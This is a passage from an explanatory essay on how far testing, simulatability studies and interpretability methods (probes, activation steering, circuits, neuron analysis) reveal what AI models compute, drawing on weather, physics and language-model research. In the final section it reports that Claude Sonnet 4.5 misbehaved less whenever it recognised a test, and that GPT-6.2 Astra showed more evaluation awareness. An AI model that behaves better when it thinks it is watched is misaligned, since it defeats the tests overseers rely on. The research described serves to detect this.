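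In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread to larger scales in all four, as they should. The researchers conclude that such models still poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors, but their evidence comes mainly from a version of NeuralGCM. In the other three models, small-scale errors were already near their upper limit at the first step, so they had little room to grow.

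In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the lack of a butterfly effect in accurate models to training data that leave out small and fast processes. They tested this on a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, training twelve networks of identical design on records that varied in completeness. Networks trained only on the slow variables, recorded at long intervals, forecast those variables well and showed no butterfly effect. A network trained on the complete record showed rapid error growth, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

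Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, behaved similarly. With one-hour steps, tiny errors grew much as they do in the physics-based model, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour network. Part of that loss may come from taking 24 times as many steps, each of which adds error. Still, the result resembles the one for planets, where the network that forecast best over long periods was not the one that computed forces.

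Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that an AI model isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a physics-based model, because it may be forecasting the weather in a different way. That is fair if people only want to know whether it will rain on Thursday. But querying Pangu-Weather to find out how far ahead weather can be predicted in principle would give a badly misleading answer.

Other recent tests make much larger changes. In *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026) let four AI models run freely for 30 days, until their forecasts no longer matched the real weather. For another 30 days they replaced one variable, such as temperature, with its true values every six hours, and checked whether the other variables also moved towards the truth. They should, because temperature, pressure and wind constrain one another in the real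 atmosphere. By the researchers' measure, the effect was strongest in Prithvi WxC, at 52.2 per cent, and weakest in GraphCast, at 20.5 per cent. The ranking is rough, since they took the true values for Prithvi WxC from a different dataset. They also had to leave the top 11 of GraphCast's 37 levels out of the temperature corrections, because correcting all 37 made the model unstable.

The closest counterpart to the council's question comes from climate research. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) raised the sea surface temperature by 2 and then 4 degrees in several AI climate models. Land should warm more than the sea, and two models, NeuralGCM-HRD and DLESyM, came fairly close to the expected pattern. Others didn't show the extra warming over land, and some even showed the land cooling. All of the models were trained on data from a climate without such warming, much as the rent program was trained on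 data from towns that never tried a rent freeze.

### Orderly responses and correct ones

Weather researchers usually decide in advance which response to look for. In *MultiEcho*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) instead record a model's complete response and study it in its own right, whether or not it is physically correct. They gave five released models short clips of nine simulated systems, including springs, bouncing balls and spreading heat. Paired clips differed in a single condition, such as the stiffness of a spring. They ran seven versions of the models this way and saved 268,506 runs.

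They keep apart three properties that are easy to run together:

- *Predictability*: a rule that has seen the model's responses at three values of the condition can predict its complete response at other values.
- *Readability*: a rule can work out from the response which value the researchers had set.
- *Physical accuracy*: the response matches what happens in the simulator.

The table gives median scores for the first two properties over 24 conditions, where 1 is perfect. The last row shows how the same rules did on the simulator's own next frame.

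| What the rules had to describe | Predictability | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.742 | 0.760 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 0.350 | 0.885 |
| C-JEPA | 0.363 | 0.455 |
| Cosmos3-Nano, no text prompt | 0.431 | 0.776 |
| Cosmos3-Nano, with a text prompt | 0.410 | 0.530 |
| The true next frame | 0.469 | 0.972 |

V-JEPA 2-AC's response usually reveals which value the researchers chose, but knowing the value doesn't help much in predicting the whole response. Similarly, a signature identifies its owner, but nobody could work out what it looks like from the owner's name.

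For physical accuracy, Zhu and Zhang compared the change in a model's prediction with the change in the true future:

relative error = size of (model's change − true change) / size of true change

A perfect model would score 0, and one that ignored the change would score 1. The tests covered a spring's stiffness, the spread of heat and the gravity acting on a bouncing ball. LeWM scored between 0.97 and 1.06 and C-JEPA between 1.03 and 1.12, so neither did noticeably better than a model that ignored the change. Yet LeWM's responses to heat were fairly orderly. For the smallest change in heat, a rule fitted to LeWM's behaviour had a relative error of 0.56, while LeWM's error about the simulated heat was 1.01. A person could therefore learn to predict LeWM's responses without learning anything true about heat.

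Cosmos3-Nano, which generates video, scored far worse on the smallest change in heat, with an error of 5.8 without a text prompt and 14.6 with one. Its images store brightness in whole steps, and the true change was smaller than one step, so even a perfect copy of the true future would have scored 1.3 after rounding. Without a prompt, almost all of the model's error was within a single step, so the 5.8 reflects the images' limited precision more than the model's physics.

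LeWM's poor scores are unsurprising, because its training videos showed a simulated robot arm and gave it no opportunity to learn how heat spreads. Zhu and Zhang also say that they did not test the strongest current systems. Their results therefore support the distinction between the three properties better than they support any general conclusion about AI models and physics.

Their work also shows that averages can mislead. For C-JEPA and heat, they measured how consistently bigger changes in the condition went with bigger changes in the output, on a scale where 1 means always. Responses averaged over many contexts scored 0.861, but within a typical context the score was only 0.186. Likewise, an official who averaged the program's response to a tax over fifty towns could find a clear pattern that hardly any of the towns follow.

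### Can a person predict the model?

Zhu and Zhang's rules are mostly neural networks, so a good rule may exist even if no person can predict the model's outputs. Researchers call a model *simulatable* to the extent that people can predict its outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) credits Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal with distinguishing two tests. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predicts the output for an altered input.

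In the user study in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), people predicted which species a program would assign to a bird. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the program's answer, even when that answer was wrong. An expert can score well on this test without knowing anything about the program. If the program is right 95 per cent of the time, an ornithologist who names every bird correctly will predict 95 per cent of its answers. To tell whether people understand the program or just know birds, researchers have to look at predictions for the birds the program gets wrong.

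In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants saw a model that predicted the prices of New York flats. The model had either two inputs or eight, and only some participants could see its formula, but all versions gave the same predictions. For each new flat, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

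People who could see a formula with two inputs were best at guessing the model's predictions, but they were no more likely to follow the model when doing so would have helped them. People who could see the formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Someone can therefore predict what a model will do without knowing when to distrust it, and knowing when to distrust it is more important for an official.

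Hase and Bansal tested explanations of less transparent models in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). Participants predicted a model's outputs without explanations and then with them, so any improvement could be attributed to the explanations. Of five methods, only two clearly helped, and each only in some tests. One was LIME, which queries a model on slight variations of an input and fits a simple formula to the results. It helped people predict models that used tables of data, but there was no clear evidence that it helped with models that used text. The other method, which relied on similar examples, helped people predict a model's outputs for altered inputs. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help them. This fits the illusion of explanatory depth, since people were again poor judges of what they had understood.

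### Asking a model to explain itself

Unlike the rent program, a language model can also offer an explanation for its answer. The explanation may sound plausible but be false, so researchers test whether it helps people predict the model's answers to altered questions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) connects these tests with the broader aim of knowing when a model is likely to be right and what its biases are.

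Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants saw a question such as "Do all birds fly?" with GPT-4's answer, and predicted its answer to a variant such as "Do some birds fly?" They then saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and predicted again.

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
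|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help, but the evidence from people is thin. Participants made 14 more correct predictions out of 700 with explanations, which could well be chance. Their confidence rose much more. Some participants used the explanations well, finding a criterion in them and applying it to the new question. Others abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

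Explanations seemed far more useful when language models replaced the human participants, raising a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. But the language model's predictions matched people's on only about 60 per cent of the questions both had answered, so it is a poor substitute for human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* also raises the concern that language models can bypass the explanations when making these predictions.

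Researchers can find out more by editing the prompt than by asking for reasons. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the paired-input experiment for language models. One AI model looks for odd behaviour in another, proposes a cause, edits the prompt to remove that cause and counts how often the behaviour persists. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, had to explain code that picks a random number, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min" but did not work as a maximum and a minimum. After the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

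An investigation of this kind costs one or two dollars and doesn't require trusting anybody's account, but a person or model has to think of the right edit. Karvonen and colleagues think many of the resulting explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so they use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth in later tests.

In one of those tests, the researchers trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved, even on kinds of prompts that were not in their training data. But when the researchers trained a different model on the same data, it predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. They found no evidence that a model has inside knowledge of itself, which suggests that its predictions about itself deserve about as much trust as those of a well-informed observer.

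Training models to give full explanations worked less well. The explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often false, so they misled stronger AI observers, though they helped weaker ones predict the model. Success in narrow tests is also a poor guide to how well a method works more broadly. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that improved results by 35 percentage points when researchers had planted a hint in the prompt, but by only 2 points on more ordinary questions. Researchers still disagree about self-explanations, and Harry Mayne and colleagues defend a more favourable view of them in *A positive case for faithfulness* (2026).

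Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can edit the prompt and rerun the model doesn't need a prediction of the result. Explanations would be most valuable when nobody can run the relevant test, but then nobody can check the explanations.

### Rare failures

No one can run every input. The official could instead draw queries at random from the kinds of towns and taxes the council expects to deal with, and count how often the program gives an absurd answer. If the program fails on a share *p* of such queries, the chance that *n* independent queries reveal no failure is

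(1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000 this is about 0.05, so after 3,000 clean queries the official can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. In general the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that failures occur less than once in a million queries would take about three million clean queries.

A limit of 0.1 per cent may be good enough for a council that runs a few hundred queries a year, but it allows up to 1,000 failures a day in a service that answers a million queries daily. Such a test can also easily miss rare faults. A program that fails once in 10,000 queries has a 74 per cent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure.

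The limit applies only to inputs like those in the sample. The official learns nothing about a rent freeze from testing three thousand ordinary tax rates, and ordinary forecasts with GraphCast would not have revealed that it becomes unstable when somebody corrects its temperatures at every level. A tester can also try extreme or unusual inputs, which may uncover faults that random queries would miss. But if the tester finds none, the formula doesn't give a failure rate, because the queries weren't a random sample. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations.

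## What does inspecting an AI model's internals add?

Tests that look only at a model's answers can miss misbehaviour, because a model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test can pass them all. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes this problem in Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero, because it had become much better at recognising them. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity that went with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then misbehaved in roughly 8 per cent of cases. The subtraction itself might have caused some of that misbehaviour, and Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

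### Reading, changing and tracing

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each with many units. Every unit produces a number, its *activation*, which changes with each input, while the network's parameters stay fixed once training ends. Anyone who has the network's files can read and alter any of these numbers.

Suppose engineers want to know whether the rent program keeps track of how many flats stand empty, which is neither an input nor an output. They run it on several hundred past months for which the council has counted the empty flats, and record the activations **h** of one layer. They then fit a formula:

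estimated empty flats = **w** · **h** + *b*

The engineers choose the weights **w** and the constant *b* that bring the estimates closest to the counts. Such a formula is called a *probe*. If it also gives good estimates for months the engineers left out of the fitting, the layer carries information about empty flats.

The program may still not use that information. If fewer flats stand empty whenever wages rise, a probe can estimate the number of empty flats from a layer that only passes on the wage figure, even though the program never calculated that number. Engineers can check for this by fitting the same probe to the raw inputs. Even if the program did calculate the number, its later layers might not use it.

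To find out whether later layers use the number, the engineers push the activations along the probe's direction and let the program finish its calculation:

**h**′ = **h** + *α***w**/|**w**|

Here *α* is the size of the push. If the program uses empty flats to predict lower rents, a push towards more empty flats should lower its predicted rents, and a bigger push should lower them further. Engineers can also set activations to zero or copy them in from another run.

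A *circuit* is a set of units and connections that does a particular job between a network's input and its output. Researchers usually look for one by altering parts of the network one at a time and keeping those that matter. They then run the circuit with everything else removed, count how often its output differs from the full network's, and try to work out what each part computes. Kevin Wang and colleagues did this for GPT-2, an early language model, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied sentences like "After Mary and John arrived, John gave a book to", which the model completes with "Mary". In the circuit they found, some parts detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

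### How a network predicts a spring

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, applied these steps to a mass on a spring (a harmonic oscillator). They trained 25 small transformers on 5,000 series of positions and velocities to predict the next pair in each series. The spring's stiffness and the time between measurements varied from series to series, so a network had to infer how each spring behaved from the earlier points.

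Without friction, the exact answer is

*x*(next) = *x* cos *θ* + (*v*/*ω*) sin *θ*

*v*(next) = *v* cos *θ* − *ωx* sin *θ*

where *x* is the position, *v* the velocity, *ω* the spring's natural frequency and *θ* the frequency times the length of the time step. The four numbers that multiply *x* and *v* form a small table, the *matrix exponential*. A network that had worked out this table could predict the next point exactly, however long the step.

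Kantamneni and colleagues compared this method with two standard approximations. A *Taylor expansion* estimates the next point from the current position, velocity, acceleration and so on. A *linear multistep method* combines rates of change from several earlier points. Both work well only for short steps. For example, if the mass starts at rest 1 centimetre to the right, half a swing later it is 1 centimetre to the left, but a Taylor expansion with three correction terms puts it 3.9 centimetres to the left. The training data included steps as long as a full swing, so a network that relied on either approximation would have made large errors.

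Each method requires the network to work out a different intermediate quantity along the way. The researchers set four criteria for deciding whether a network uses a method:

1. A probe can read the method's intermediate quantity from the activations.
2. Networks from which a probe reads it more accurately also predict better.
3. The quantity accounts for most of the variation in some of the activations.
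4. Changing the quantity inside the network changes the output as the method implies.

The first two criteria show only correlation. The researchers count the third as weak evidence of a causal role and the fourth as strong evidence.

| | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a probe reads the quantity (*R*²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of readability with accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
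| Share of the activations' variation explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that still beat guessing after the replacement | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

For the last row, the researchers replaced a layer's activations with ones reconstructed from the intermediate quantity alone. With the matrix exponential, the altered networks' errors were about a tenth of those with the other two methods. When they also recalculated the quantity for a different time step and inserted the result, the networks predicted as if the measurements had come at the new interval. This again worked best with the matrix exponential.

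Someone who had only probed the networks, and only for the Taylor expansion, could have concluded that they use Taylor expansions. The researchers suspect that those scores are a by-product. When they built artificial activations only from the matrix exponential, probes for the other two quantities scored about as well as on the real networks.

The result is good but narrow. For springs with friction, the matrix exponential explained only 16 per cent of the activations' variation, and the study reports no successful interventions. The networks were very small and the data had no noise. The researchers also had to think of the candidate methods themselves, and they can't rule out that the networks combine the matrix exponential with something else. The spring was easier than the planets in one respect, because the networks received velocities as well as positions and so had the complete state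 of the system.

### Pushing a ball inside a video game

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied probes and pushes to IRIS and DIAMOND, two models that learn to predict the screen of old Atari games. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks, a probe could read the ball's horizontal position from both models, with an *R*² of 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND. The same kind of probe did worse than a constant guess when Zhang fitted it to the raw pixels or to an untrained network.

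The probes for the paddle and the score did even better, with an *R*² above 0.999. But they did almost exactly as well on the raw pixels, so those results show nothing about what the models learned. Probes could read even the ball's position nearly as well from the part of IRIS that compresses each image (0.83) as from the part that predicts the next one.

Zhang then pushed the activations in a middle layer of IRIS along the probes' directions. Bigger pushes changed the predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these quantities. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the spring, because a large enough push in almost any direction would probably disturb a network's output, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Zhang also measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way. A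 better test would push the ball's encoded position to the left and check that the next predicted screen shows the ball further left.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues explain why such comparisons matter. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Using the standard methods of the time, they found that parts of its brain seemed to respond to human emotions. They had run so many statistical tests that some were bound to come out positive by chance. According to Méloux and colleagues, probes and even causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. They want researchers to test every explanation against explicit alternatives, as statisticians do.

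### A chip that neuroscientists could not explain

Complete access to a system's internals doesn't guarantee understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. It has 3,510 transistors, and engineers know exactly how it works. Jonas and Kording used a simulation that others had built from photographs of the chip, which was exact enough to run the original games. They could record every wire and alter any part while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

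"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing transistors one at a time from a simulated chip that ran video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped every game from starting. Some of the others stopped only one game, so a careless researcher might have concluded that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. Such transistors do simple jobs, like helping to add two numbers, that only one game happened to need while starting up. A few transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest point on the screen, though none had a direct role in setting it. A probe of an AI model can mislead in the same way, by finding activity that tracks a property but has no direct role in producing it.

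Jonas and Kording concluded that their methods found real structure in the data but produced far less understanding of the chip than an electrical engineering student has. This counts against the strong version of the thesis, because they had a perfect simulation, could run any experiment on it and could predict the chip's behaviour by running it, yet still had no explanation.

Chips do have an explanation people can understand, in terms of adders and memory registers rather than single transistors, so Jonas and Kording's study doesn't show that inspection is hopeless. They note that their experiments would have been more revealing if the chip had repeated one arithmetic operation instead of loading whole games. They also think someone who guessed the right structure could test that guess fairly easily. Kantamneni and colleagues studied networks with a single task and began with three guesses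 to test about the method the networks used.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it a paradox that people know every number in a neural network and still don't understand the system. They want an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. For example, if a calculator finds 25 × 16 by computing 100 × 4, an explanation in which it adds up sixteen 25s gives the right answer but misdescribes the method. Mechanistic interpretability depends on people being able to understand the methods that networks learn, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit is a conjecture.

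### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even a circuit that passes its test perfectly may be one of many that do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two inner layers of three units each, so they could try every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had about 536 possible readings on average. One reading might be "at least one input is 1, but not both", and another "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the other way round". Together, the circuits and their readings gave more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

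Intervening on the network did not single out one explanation. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that matched their intermediate steps. To test a match, they gave a step in the algorithm the value it would have had for another input, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Widening the network's inner layers from two units to five raised the typical number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000.

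The problem may be less severe in practice. Running a circuit on its own shows that it is enough to produce the behaviour, not that the full network relies on it, so several different circuits can pass the test. Researchers could also remove the circuit, leave everything else in place and see whether the behaviour disappears, and Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria like this. They also found fewer explanations when a network had to compute several functions at once, up to four, and a language model has to compute many more. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, and they think it is up to others to show that the problem goes away at scale.

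Méloux and colleagues also consider it reasonable to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network, without asking whether it is the only one. But like Breiman's equally accurate models, these explanations may lead to different predictions about a change that nobody has tried.

### The dispute over aims

*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the field's founders compared it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, and hoped it might help people anticipate problems in models not yet built.

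In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that explaining a model's internal mechanism is the wrong goal. An advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, a far smaller model should be able to do the same job. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They add that such research has a poor record. For example, Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

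This argument is strong against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but much weaker against explaining one behaviour. The circuit that picks "Mary" takes a few sentences to describe, although GPT-2 as a whole would take far more. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves propose studying patterns of activity across many units, as meteorologists study pressure systems rather than molecules. That still involves reading and changing activations. Like Israeli and Goldenfeld with their cellular automata, they are looking for a coarser level at which simple rules hold, so they object more to where researchers look inside a model than to looking inside at all.

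Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reached a related conclusion. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he explained that the team had stopped aiming for a complete account of a network and now wanted results it could check on current models. It had spent much of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders*, second networks that re-describe a model's activations as combinations of a few "features", in the hope that each feature means one thing. The team kept improving how closely the autoencoders reproduced the activations without learning how useful that was. When it tried them on practical tasks, such as building a detector that would hold up on unfamiliar data, the results were mostly disappointing. On Sonnet 4.5, a pattern that researchers found by comparing just two prompts worked at least as well as the autoencoders. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become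 "a big convert to probes". His team still regards full reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several.

Late in 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gave the ambitious programme some unexpected support. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single units, or *neurons*, seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that this was mostly a misreading, and estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Much of the apparent inconsistency arises because a neuron's original job has expanded to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure comes from preliminary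 audits and depends on what counts as one job.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Bible, but in both cases it adds the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

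A neuron's description is useful only if it allows people to predict what the neuron does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave descriptions to a second AI model and set it three tasks:

- *Predict* whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The model was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy comparison, since few random passages mention, say, Colorado.
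- *Simulate* the neuron word by word. When the researchers switched the neuron off and put the simulated values in its place, they repaired 73 per cent of the damage that a perfect simulation could have repaired.
- *Write* text to activate the neuron. The text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments.

However, a person could understand every neuron a model uses and still be unable to follow what they do together, as with the cells in the Game of Life. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each word or fragment to keep its predictions almost as good. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, though the share of neurons needed fell from 38 per cent to 22 per cent.

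### Asking questions about activations

Some researchers combine the two approaches by training one language model to answer questions about another's activations. In *LatentQA* (2024), Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt gave a model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations. They inserted these into a second model and trained it to answer questions such as how the first model would speak. They knew the right answers because they had written the instruction. After training, people can ask the second model about activations whose meaning nobody knows.

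A person who uses such a system asks one opaque model about another, without inspecting anything. The answer may be fluent but false, just as a model's explanation of itself may be. The answering model may also guess. If the activations reveal that the conversation is about tax, it can produce many plausible statements about tax that are unrelated to what the other model is computing.

Researchers therefore need to check the answers in other ways. They can train a secret into a model and see whether the system finds it. Adam Karvonen and colleagues did this in *Activation Oracles* (2025), using models that had learned to give hints about a word without ever saying it. To detect guessing, researchers can compare the system with one that sees only the text of the conversation. If the system answers that the first model is planning to refuse, they can alter the activations that supposedly carry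 the plan and see whether the model complies. A planted secret is the cleanest of these checks because somebody knows the truth, but it may be easier to find than something a model picked up in ordinary training.

### How different are the two approaches?

Researchers who claim to have found a mechanism test the claim by predicting what an intervention will do. For example, some claimed that a single direction in a language model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. Google DeepMind points out that, if so, removing that direction should stop the model from refusing. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise inserted a new time step and checked the prediction. An official who enters two tax rates and compares the rents is doing the same sort of experiment, but changes an input rather than something in the middle of the calculation.

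Being able to change a model's internals adds less when an input already controls the quantity of interest. The council may suspect that the rent program uses building permits as a sign that newcomers are coming. Permits are one of its inputs, so the official can vary them and see how the rents change, and finding the units that carry the permit figure would add little. By contrast, no setting on Sonnet 4.5 controlled whether it recognised a test. Testers could write more realistic tests, but they couldn't be sure that any of them passed as real use, so being able to change the activations was much more useful.

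Inspection can also reveal something that a model's outputs don't show. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Such models seem to have forgotten it when judged by their answers, but the researchers found evidence in the neurons that most of the methods had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, in which case somebody might be able to bring it back. Inspection had less of an advantage in detecting harmful text. Neurons that the researchers picked by their meaning beat a keyword search but usually did worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples, and nobody needs to understand how such a classifier works in order to use it.

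Changing a model's activations may produce a combination that no input would ever cause, whereas a query always sends the model through its normal working. The output may then come from a pathway that the model hardly uses. If a researcher removes an important part, the rest of the network may also compensate, making that part look unimportant. Researchers who find a mechanism by changing activations should therefore also test whether it predicts the model's responses to new, ordinary inputs.

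If those predictions succeed, people who know the mechanism need far fewer queries. Someone who knows that a network uses the matrix exponential can expect it to handle long time steps as well as short ones, and can explain why. That goes beyond simulatability, which doesn't require knowing the network's method. But this is knowledge of the network, and Sullivan's argument implies that evidence about the spring has to come from the spring. If engineers discovered that the rent program relies on permits as a sign of newcomers, the council would know not to trust the program's forecast for a ban on new building, but it would still need evidence from the town about what such a ban does to rents.
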